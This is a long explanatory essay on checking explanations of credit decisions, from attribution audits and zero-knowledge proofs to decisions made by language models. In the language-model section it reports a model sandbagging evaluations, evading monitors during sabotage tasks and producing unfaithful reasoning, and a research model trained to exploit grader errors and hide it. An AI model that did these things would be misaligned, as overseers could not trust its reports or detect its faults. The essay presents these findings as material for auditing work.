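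Derived figures can mislead even more. A step in an agent may push the result one way directly and the other way through a later step. In one of Mahale's examples, a step has an effect of −0.10 directly and +0.40 through a later step, for a total of +0.30. The share that passes through the later step is then 133%, which makes no sense as a share. Mahale therefore wants providers to record each effect with its sign and to report how often they had to leave a share undefined.

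The most serious objection is that a complete and consistent record can preserve a wrong explanation. Record-keeping can also encourage manipulation. *Record Sufficiency* cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some respondents described co-workers falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A tamper-evident log would expose those changes if an outsider held the log's earlier roots. It would not detect a record that was false from the start, because a signature on a packet proves only who issued it and that nobody has changed it. Cryptographic proofs of the calculation itself could go further.

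If the lender's tool swapped the two attributions, giving the debt 8.5 points and the late payment 6.5, every field in the record would still be filled in and the signature would still be valid. The letter would list debt as the main reason, and the applicant might spend a year paying it off. An auditor who reran model 3.2 could find the mistake.

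## Checking an explanation without seeing the model

An auditor can detect an invented or swapped attribution by rerunning the credit model, but applicants and consumer groups can't rerun it. A lender that treats its model as a trade secret may not want an auditor to rerun it either. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check explanations without revealing the model.

### Comparing many explained decisions

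A consumer group could collect a lender's decisions and explanations from thousands of loan applicants and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this would take. The auditor in the paper receives a random sample of cases, with the model's decision on each and an explanation of that decision, but can't see the model or choose the cases.

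In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions within that region. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant that it refuses everyone with an income between €28,000 and €32,000 and at least two late payments. The auditor can test this rule by checking whether the lender approved any other applicant in the sample who fits the description, since the rule would be wrong about that applicant.

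Let f be the model, R the region and g the rule. The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

local loss = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ lies in R ]

The auditor sets a threshold γ, such as 10%, and counts an explanation as false if its local loss reaches γ. The auditor then tries to estimate what share of all the lender's explanations are false.

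Finding people to test a rule on is difficult. If the rule in an explanation applies to 1 applicant in 100,000, then 1,000 explained decisions contain on average about 0.01 other cases to test it against.

| Share of applicants an explanation covers | Average test cases per explanation in 1,000 decisions | Decisions needed for 100 test cases per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
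| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 million |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove two bounds that follow the same pattern. Let λ be the share of applicants in the smallest region, ε₁ the error the auditor tolerates in the threshold (as a fraction of γ), and ε₂ the error it tolerates in the final estimate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, one auditing method succeeds with

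1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

decisions. In the other direction, for every auditing method there is some model and some set of explanations on which it has at least a one-in-three chance of failing, unless it sees a number of decisions that grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. Making the regions ten times smaller therefore requires roughly ten times as much data.

The bounds are more useful for showing how the required sample grows than for choosing a sample size. For a region that covers 1 applicant in 100,000, with a threshold of 10% and tolerances of 1%, the constants in the published proof give a lower bound that rules out only audits of about 15 decisions or fewer. The upper bound is on the order of 100 billion decisions. If the region covers 1 applicant in a billion, the lower bound rises to about 73,000 decisions.

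### Why the regions are small

A lender could make its explanations easier to audit by having each one cover more people. But a simple rule matches a complicated model only across similar applicants, so an explanation that covers more people is usually wrong more often.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use an artificial example to show how severe this trade-off can be. The data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, any straight-line rule for a ball-shaped region is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of factors. With 20 factors, that limit is about 1 person in 1.2 billion, so a lender with a billion customers could expect to find fewer than one other person to test the rule on.

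Real credit models are easier to check than this. A logistic regression has a straight boundary between approval and refusal, so one correct rule can cover everyone. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg didn't measure any regions on loan data, and their practical examples are mostly about images. They accept that auditing can work for tabular data with few factors if the lender uses Anchors, a method that looks for the largest region in which the decision stays almost constant. A model with 652 factors, like the complex ones in the FinRegLab study, would probably be much harder to audit.

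*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports the negative result with a more general theory. It examines when a sample is enough to estimate the average decision in each person's region, as an auditor of Anchors explanations must do. A central quantity is the largest number of people one can pick so that none of them lies in another's region. This number is 1 if everyone shares one region, and a modest sample is then enough however complicated the model is. If there are many small, separate regions, the number is large and the audit can require a very large sample.

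They also prove that an auditor may be unable to make the estimate even with complete knowledge of the model. The average decision in a region depends on which people are in it, and the model doesn't contain that information. An auditor with access to a credit model may therefore still need data about the lender's applicants.

### What a pooled sample can catch

An auditor can answer some questions with less data than these bounds suggest. If each explanation's rule covers 1 applicant in 100,000, almost none of 1,000 explanations has a test case, but together they have about ten. With 3,200 decisions, there would be about 100 test cases. If the lender had made up its rules and they were wrong half the time, the auditor would soon notice.

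Pooling the cases in this way estimates the average local loss. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose not to use that measure because it can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. An applicant wants to know how reliable her own explanation is, but an average of 5% could mean that every rule is wrong for one person in twenty, or that nine in ten rules are perfect and the rest are wrong half the time.

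Auditing would be much easier if the auditor could submit invented applications. If these resembled real applications, the auditor could place a few hundred inside one region and measure the local loss directly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg excluded this option because they expect firms to disclose as little as possible.

Their framework also assumes that each explanation gives the auditor a region and a rule. American refusal notices give neither, so a consumer group that collected them couldn't begin this kind of audit. SHAP also falls outside the framework. An attribution of 8.5 points for a late payment implies nothing about how the model will treat anyone else, so another person's result can't contradict it.

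Passing the audit wouldn't prove the explanations are truthful, since a rule can match the model's decisions and still mislead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users and the organisations that represent them can never guarantee that a complex model's explanations are true, and that the only solution is an auditor with more access to the model. This conclusion is too strong for simple models with few factors, but it fits the large models for which people most need explanations.

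### Proving that the lender followed the procedure

A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. Researchers had already applied such proofs to the predictions of machine learning models. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, extended them to explanations, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. A lender would use their system as follows:

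1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short string that fixes the model's internal numbers, called weights, without revealing them. The lender also commits to a secret random number. The general structure of the model is public.
2. An applicant sends her data and a random number of her own.
3. The lender adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate 300 altered versions of her application. Since each side contributed a number, neither can steer the result.
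4. The lender runs the model on the original application and the altered versions, and fits a simple formula to the results, as in LIME.
5. It selects the five factors with the largest weights in that formula. These are the explanation.
6. It sends her the decision, the explanation and the proof. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment.

The settings of the explanation method, such as how much the altered versions may differ from the original, are either public or part of the commitment, so the lender can't adjust them for a particular applicant.

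Proving every step of LIME would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues rely on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. To fit the formula, the lender minimises a quantity that combines prediction errors with a penalty for large weights. The lender also supplies a second set of numbers, which the proof uses to calculate a lower bound on the minimum without repeating the search for it. If the value the lender reached is within a small distance ε of that bound, it is also within ε of the minimum. The system looks up values in a table for functions that proof software handles badly, such as exponentials.

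### Proof times on small models

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets, two about credit and one about income, with 14 to 23 factors. They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and random forests that combined the votes of five or six decision trees. The server had 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory.

| Model and method | Time to create a proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
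|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17 KB |

BorderLIME deals with applicants who are far from the approval line. All 300 altered versions of such an application may receive the same decision, so LIME has no difference to explain. BorderLIME first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes, then explains the model there. This resembles Shanklin and colleagues' argument for a baseline close to the approval line. In these tests, BorderLIME was at least as faithful as LIME and sometimes more so, but its proofs took about four times as long to create.

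The lender does most of the computing, as it should. At 1.2 minutes per proof, one server could handle about 1,200 refusals a day, and a million refusals would take it more than two years. The tests did not deliberately use parallel computing, so a lender could probably create proofs faster. It could also create them only for applicants who ask for one.

Accuracy and model size are bigger obstacles. Making the networks compatible with the proof software, which can't handle ordinary decimals, reduced their accuracy by about 1%. The explanations matched the models better when LIME used 5,000 altered versions of the input instead of 300, but the published proof times are for 300. The system has to prove the model's output for every altered version, so proofs for a credit model with hundreds of trees would take much longer than for a forest with six.

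### What a valid proof leaves open

| Claim | Does a valid proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| The committed model produced this result from these inputs | Yes |
| The explanation comes from the same model | Yes |
| The lender followed the stated procedure | Yes, to within a fixed tolerance |
| The procedure describes the model faithfully | No |
| The inputs are true | No |
| The lender trained the model properly | No |
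| The wording of the refusal letter matches the explanation | No |

The first three rows are an advance on a signed record, which establishes none of those claims. But the fourth row matters a great deal with LIME, because the LIME tools did little better than a random choice of factors in the FinRegLab tests on complex models. A lender that proved it had run one of those tools correctly would still have produced a poor list of reasons.

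More computing power won't necessarily solve this. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) traces an error in LIME to a constraint that its explanations violate, and taking more samples cannot fix that error. On COMPAS data, it found that the model had little local structure for any such method to describe.

ExpProof also ranks factors by the size of their weights and ignores the sign, like the absolute rankings in the FinRegLab study. The explanation shows the sign of each weight, so an applicant could notice a factor that counted in her favour. She probably couldn't do so once the lender had turned the list into reason codes.

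A proof can show that the lender processed the inputs correctly, but not that the inputs are true. The applicant needs to know the inputs to check the proof, though, so the lender would have to show her every entry it used. She might find an error in them before running any software.

Training is a further gap, because a firm can build a model whose explanations look harmless although its decisions are biased. Yadav and colleagues leave this to zero-knowledge proofs of training, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls substantially harder than proofs of a model's output. One system in the survey, Confidential-PROFITT, lets a firm prove that it trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint while keeping the tree and the data secret. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents a proof of training for XGBoost, the program behind one of FinRegLab's complex models. The proof shows that a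 model came from a committed dataset by the stated training procedure, but someone would still have to check what was in the dataset.

### Research since ExpProof

*Verified SHAP* (2026) presents an algorithm that calculates exact SHAP values for neural networks or, if stopped early, gives limits within which the true value is certain to lie. It can handle larger problems than earlier exact methods could. Auditors could use the results to test the accuracy of faster tools that only estimate SHAP values, but whoever calculates the results needs access to the model.

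Other researchers have worked on proofs about training data. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) examines how someone with little computing power could check a claim about which training examples influenced a model. *ZK-Value* (2026) offers zero-knowledge proofs of what individual pieces of data are worth, using a version of Shapley values. These proofs could help settle who should be paid for data, but they would not show a refused applicant whether her late payment or her debt weighed more in the decision.

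*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied the technique to a much larger model, the language model DeepSeek-V3, but described the calculation as still very demanding. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of tools for governing AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined sold zero-knowledge proofs of model outputs. It rated the technique as needing more research because creating the proofs is far too demanding for the largest models. A lender's model is tiny by comparison, so that difficulty alone is a weaker reason not to use the proofs in credit.

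### What explanations give away

Firms have a technical reason to be careful with detailed explanations, which can reveal how a secret model works. Suppose a secret scorecard adds up points, and a firm tells an applicant that her four late payments lowered her score by 8 points compared with someone who had none. If each late payment counts equally, anyone can work out that each one takes off 2 points. A full set of attributions would reveal the weight of every factor on which she differs from the baseline, so a few explanations could expose the entire formula.

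Counterfactual explanations show where the boundary between approval and refusal lies. If the model is a weighted sum of 20 factors, 20 different points exactly on that boundary are generally enough to determine it. A model made of hundreds of trees has a much more irregular boundary, so each explanation reveals less of it. Simple models, which are the easiest to explain, are therefore also the easiest to reconstruct. SCHUFA no longer has to worry about reconstruction of its new score, because it published the scoring points itself.

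Explanations can also leak training data. If a lender explains a refusal by showing the applicant a real customer it approved, it discloses part of that customer's file. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) cites studies of both model copying and training-data exposure. The method it proposes also protects the applicant, who could obtain a counterfactual without revealing her current data to the institution. This would suit someone who wants to know where she stands before she applies.

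Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent these leaks. Yadav and colleagues guarantee only that the proof reveals nothing about the model beyond what the decisions and explanations already reveal. Even this guarantee takes extra work, and the main version of *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, lacks it. That version is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. If a firm used proofs from this version for a secret model, the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

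How far the risk of leakage justifies secrecy depends on who asks for explanations and how often. An applicant who receives four reason codes learns almost nothing about the model. A competitor who could request unlimited explanations for invented applicants might learn a great deal, but a lender can prevent that by explaining only real decisions. The risk is therefore a good reason to limit the number and detail of explanations given to strangers, but a much weaker reason to refuse access to an auditor who is bound by confidentiality.

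### How much an auditor needs to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, documentation and the firm's own test results.

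They give several reasons why outputs alone are not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so testing can reveal faults but can't rule them out. The auditor also can't examine parts of the system separately, such as a filter that changes the model's output. A firm that knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Explanation methods that use only inputs and outputs are also often misleading, and white-box access allows others that draw on the model's internal calculations.

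Casper and colleagues take most of their evidence from language and image models, and the argument for seeing the weights is weaker for a credit model with a few dozen factors. An auditor can check Shapley values against a known baseline using only queries, and seeing the weights wouldn't change the result. But the auditor can't get the baseline from queries, nor the rule for grouping factors into reason codes, the training data, or proof that the queried model is the one in use. All but the proof are outside-the-box information, and access to it may be more useful than access to the weights for explanations of credit decisions.

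The paper reports the firms' reply only second-hand. While lobbying the EU on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than access to source code. It gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Google had a point about source code, which describes how a program works but not what a model learned from its data. The expert in the Houston teachers' case had access to code and still couldn't reproduce the scores. But that failure supports wider access at least as much as it supports black-box testing. Google was also talking about performance, and a test can show that a model predicts defaults accurately without showing why a particular person was refused.

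*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box access, which requires no knowledge of how the model works inside, carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access, and shows how the system would actually behave. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues also find queries useful, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

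### Keeping the auditor's access confidential

Firms worry that an auditor could leak a model or the data behind it. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguards, most of them already common in other industries.

A firm can keep the model on its own servers and let the auditor run tests through a remote connection. The auditor could develop those tests on mock versions of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real versions. The connection needs careful design, because some internal results could be used to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which a firm can object to a request and someone else decides.

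Auditors can also work on the firm's premises, which gives them more freedom than a remote connection but costs more. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

Finally, the law can punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as it does in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk to about the level posed by a firm's own employees. Employees may even be the greater risk, since competitors try to hire them. This is plausible, but the paper offers no figures on leaks by either group.

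Besides leaks, firms may worry that an audit will expose poor performance or careless management, which could damage their reputation or make them liable. As far as is publicly known, all external audits of leading AI systems up to early 2024 relied on black-box access, sometimes with limited documentation. Casper and colleagues see this as a sign that firms won't grant more access unless the law requires it. They also warn that a weak audit can make people trust a system without good reason, and they want every audit report to state what access the auditor had.

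Unlike a cryptographic proof, confidential access requires the applicant to trust the auditor, just as she has to trust a judge who alone sees a firm's trade secret. The auditor also examines the model at one point in time, and the lender could change it before making later decisions.

A lender could combine an on-site audit with a proof for each applicant. An auditor would inspect the model on site, test whether its explanations are faithful, check the training data and confirm that the published commitment belongs to that model. Each applicant could then use her own proof to verify that the inspected model had made her decision and produced her explanation. The arrangement would work best for models that rarely change, because a lender that retrained its model every month would need a new commitment and another inspection each time.

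## Decisions made with large language models

An auditor can test the explanation of a credit score because a credit model takes a fixed list of factors and returns one number, whereas a large language model takes text and returns text. Suppose a lender gives a language model its lending policy, an applicant's credit file and her letter about a late payment, and asks it to approve or refuse the loan. She writes, "I missed the March payment because I had left my job to care for my mother, but I have been back at work since June."

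### Why weighted factors fit poorly

It isn't clear what the factors in that sentence are. An attribution method could treat each word as a factor, but "back" means little without "at work". It could use facts instead, such as the months without a job, but then someone must decide where one fact ends and the next begins. Each factor also needs a baseline for comparison. Deleting the sentence, replacing it with a neutral one and stating the opposite are different baselines, and may produce different attributions. If each word in a 300-word letter is a factor, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations to try, so any Shapley calculation would be a rough estimate.

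Attribution is also difficult because a language model's output becomes part of its input. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If it writes 400 words of reasoning before the word "refuse", that reasoning is part of the input. An attribution for "refuse" might then give most of the weight to the model's own sentence "Her income is unstable", without showing where that sentence came from.

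Because a large language model picks tokens partly at random, it may approve an application in one run and refuse it in the next. A lender can still measure a sentence's effect by deleting it and comparing the results, but this takes many runs. If the model refuses the applicant in 60 of 100 runs, and in 45 of 100 without the sentence about her job, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. With 1,000 runs of each version, the margin would be about 4.

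Many systems also search for documents or call a model several times. One call might summarise the applicant's letter and leave out "since June", and the next might refuse the loan because she has no job. The proposed records for agents therefore log every step.

Developers and researchers have four main kinds of explanation to offer instead.

| Explanation | What it reports | What an outsider needs to check it |
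|---|---|---|
| The model's stated reasons | Text in which the model gives grounds for its answer | Many runs of the same model with altered inputs |
| Narrated attributions | Another model's factors, put into sentences | The attributions and the other model |
| Attribution graph | Internal steps that led to the next word | The model's weights and a trained imitation of its layers |
| Matches in the training text | Training documents that share wording with the output | The training data |

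### The model's own reasons

A lender can ask a large language model why it refused a loan. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Both kinds of explanation are easy to obtain and read, but the model generates them in the same way as any other text, so they can be plausible but false.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases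 on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models a task closer to real decisions about people: screening job applications that differed only in details indicating the candidate's race or gender. When the prompt included realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. A rejected candidate who read the models' written reasoning would have found only ordinary remarks about skills and experience, with no sign of this bias.

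In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, partly defended the reliability of models' written reasoning. It used hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. This is reassuring about elaborate plans but less so for loan applicants, because a model can react to a name, a postcode or a foreign turn of phrase without writing anything down.

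Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its reasoning is less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. The more detailed system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

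Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, which a lender wouldn't do. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Monitorability also differs from faithfulness, since reasoning could reveal a plan to sabotage a test but omit that a postcode influenced a decision. But outsiders have less reason to treat a model's reasoning as a record of how it reached a decision if the model can control that reasoning more easily. OpenAI concludes that auditors also need methods other than reading the reasoning.

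Model design may add to the problem. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it out as text. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

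An outsider with enough access to the model can repeat the hint test, or change the name on an application and count the refusals. A refused applicant has just one answer and often sees only a summary of the model's reasoning.

### Putting another model's numbers into words

A lender can avoid some of these problems by letting a conventional credit model make the decision and using a language model only to write the explanation. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can report a ranking of factors they are given, and whether they can work one out themselves.

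They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 loans from the US lender LendingClub, with 24 factors each. They ranked the XGBoost model's factors by SHAP values, and the logistic regression's by multiplying each coefficient by the borrower's value for that factor. They then drew 500 borrowers, a quarter from each combination of predicted and actual outcome, and queried GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

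When the prompt contained the ranking, the language models reproduced it correctly in all but one of 3,000 answers. In that answer, Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". In a refusal letter, this error would have been a much more serious claim about the applicant.

This test only required copying, though. The answers were bare lists, so they couldn't get the direction of an effect wrong, as the small language model in Pratama and Tseng's audit did. The near-perfect score therefore doesn't show that the same models would write accurate letters.

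The second task was to name the four most important factors without ranking them. The table shows how many of the four were right on average. Choosing four of the 24 factors at random would get 0.7 right on average.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
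| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Without examples, two of the three language models did worse than chance on the logistic regression. They received the borrower's data, the predicted risk and the actual outcome, but had no access to the credit model, so they could only guess from general ideas about lending. Geng and colleagues suggest that these ideas match the XGBoost model better because it predicts default better.

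The reference ranking may be another reason for the low scores, because multiplying a coefficient by a borrower's value compares the borrower with someone whose value is zero. Unless the researchers centred the values first, a factor that is large for everybody could rank near the top of every list, even though no loan officer would give it as the reason for a particular decision.

Giving the models two worked examples helped, but even the best result was only about half right. Gemini never returned a complete list when asked to rank all 24 factors. These are no longer the newest models, and a newer one might be more accurate, but its answers would still be guesses about a credit model it had no access to. The data also cover only people who had received loans, so the study doesn't test explanations of actual refusals.

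An examiner who has the attributions can automatically compare them with the letter. If the language model made up the reasons itself, the lender may have no attributions to check them against.

### Attribution graphs

Other researchers study a model's internal computations instead of reading what it writes. Anthropic described one such method in March 2025 in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and the next word.

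A language model processes text in layers of many small units, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers work around this in five steps:

1. They train a second network to imitate part of each layer with many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these new units, called features, respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. They run the original model on a prompt, note which features are active, and add correction terms for everything the imitation gets wrong.
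3. They hold the model's attention fixed, meaning the choice of which earlier words each word draws on. The direct effects of features on one another then simply add up.
4. They delete weak links, group similar features by hand and label the groups.
5. They change some features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This would not be expected if the model had merely memorised the answer.

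The graphs can also contradict a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path to estimate the total and another to find the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of carrying the 1.

Anthropic's researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these show only a fraction of what the model does. The graphs don't explain why the model attends to some words rather than others, and their correction terms are gaps that no one can interpret. They also leave out features that affect the result by staying inactive. Researchers needed hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

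A loan application can run to thousands of words, and each graph covers only one word of output. The graph for "refuse" might lead back mainly to reasoning the model had already written, so an analyst would need further graphs to explain it. At present, the method is better suited to investigating a suspected fault than to explaining every refusal.

In May 2025, Anthropic released free software for making such graphs, which it had developed with the research group Decode Research. The software works with models whose weights are public, including Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. People can also create graphs in a browser on the website Neuronpedia. Outsiders can therefore repeat every step on these models, but they can't use the software on Claude because they don't have its weights.

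### Matches in the training text

A language model learns from a vast collection of documents, so one might try to explain an answer by finding the documents behind it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI introduced OLMoTrace, which searches a model's training data for passages that match parts of its output word for word.

The tool first finds every stretch of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, roughly 20 for an answer of 400 tokens. For each, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole conversation. The data contain about 4.6 trillion tokens, but a search takes only a few seconds because the institute has indexed them.

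This search works for the institute's OLMo models because the institute publishes their training data. Most developers don't publish theirs, for commercial or legal reasons. A developer could run the same search on its own secret data and publish the results, but outsiders wouldn't know what it had left out.

A passage that matches the model's output didn't necessarily cause it. If the model writes that "irregular income is a sign of higher risk", the phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it without any particular one of them. The tool also misses documents that taught the model the same idea in other words. To prove that a document made a difference, a developer would have to retrain the model without it and compare the answers, which is far too expensive to do for every refusal. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as causes or as supporting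 evidence.

The matches can still be useful to an applicant. If the model cited a rule that her lender doesn't have, a match might show that the wording came from another country's lending guide. That may explain the mistake, but not how much it counted against her.

### Whether developers understand their own tools

Sensible labels for a language model's internal features are weak evidence that the tool used to find those features works. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, a technique related to Anthropic's, to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the resulting features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as features from trained models. A firm that shows only labelled features has therefore not shown that those features describe what its model learned.

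Interventions, such as replacing Texas with California, are much better evidence because they can fail. A sceptic can repeat them on an open model, choose different prompts and publish the failures, whereas on a closed model the developer chooses which prompts to report. Replication on Gemma shows that the method can work on a small model, but a particular graph of Claude could still be wrong, because a larger model may compute things differently and the imitation of its layers may be less accurate.

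A developer can also test its tools on a model with a known fault, much as Katakam tested attribution methods on artificial data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to exploit the known errors of an automated grader and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

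The result supports giving auditors more than query access. It is weaker evidence for the internal tools, because the successful teams could also search the training data and question the model. Anthropic later published a similar model built on Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B, so outsiders can now try their own tools on it.

Reports of failure are also informative. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and said they would give this research less priority. OpenAI's statement about Astra is credible for a similar reason, since the company had little to gain from saying that its model was harder to monitor. But readers can't recalculate the decrease and have to trust OpenAI's choice of tests.

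External reviews could fill part of this gap. In October 2025, METR published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. The review assessed the company's overall argument about risk, not whether particular internal explanations were accurate. There appears to be no public external review of the accuracy of attribution graphs for a closed model. A reviewer could test this by planting several faults in copies of the model, keeping the list from the developer's team and counting how many the team's tools find.

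### The Dutch draft

European regulators have begun to ask whether firms may use language models at all for decisions they must explain. In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance on the GDPR's right to an explanation of fully automated decisions.

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a person who asks for an explanation should receive the data that affected the decision, the weight of each factor in her case, and the algorithm's steps, including intermediate scores. The organisation that made the decision must also explain how the data relate to it. A language model provides no reliable figure for the weight of each factor, and the steps it writes out may not be the ones that affected the decision.

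According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the authority's draft places models on a scale from insightful to opaque. Its example of an insightful model is a formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. Tools such as SHAP, or counterfactuals, may make larger models partly transparent, but firms may have to add further information. The authority sees no technique yet that explains an opaque model's decisions well enough. A firm that wants to use an opaque model must determine beforehand whether it can meet its duty to explain.

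The draft also rejects language models' explanations of their own answers. In its example, a model asked for the square root of 9 answers "3" and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but doesn't explain how the model arrived at it. The experiments with hints and the graph of Claude's addition support the authority on this point.

Mondaq, in an article for companies, reads the draft as suggesting that automated decisions with an opaque language model may be "practically impossible" to make lawfully. That goes a little further than PPC Land's account, in which better techniques could help and each firm must assess its own system. The draft may change. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and in its notice for a CPDP workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority announced the guidance for later in the year.

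Under the draft, a lender could still have a language model extract facts from the letter into fixed fields, such as "reason for missed payment: caring for a relative" and "employed since: June", and let a simple scorecard decide. The lender could then state the weight of each field, and the applicant could compare the fields with what she wrote. The model might misread her letter, but she is well placed to notice. The decision would leave out anything in her letter that has no field, which may be the information the lender wanted a language model to consider.

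### Testing, and the comparison with people

Some writers consider this standard too high. The philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 paper on medical AI that reliable results can matter more than explanations, since doctors have long prescribed effective drugs without knowing how they work. On this view, a lender should show that its system predicts repayment well and treats groups fairly, but need not trace how the system reached each decision.

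Testing can reveal things that explanations do not. Karvonen and Marks found differences in candidates' results by changing details and counting the outcomes, while the written reasoning showed none of these differences. The Dutch draft describes a Finnish man whose loan application a lender refused automatically. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A test that changed those two entries would have shown the same.

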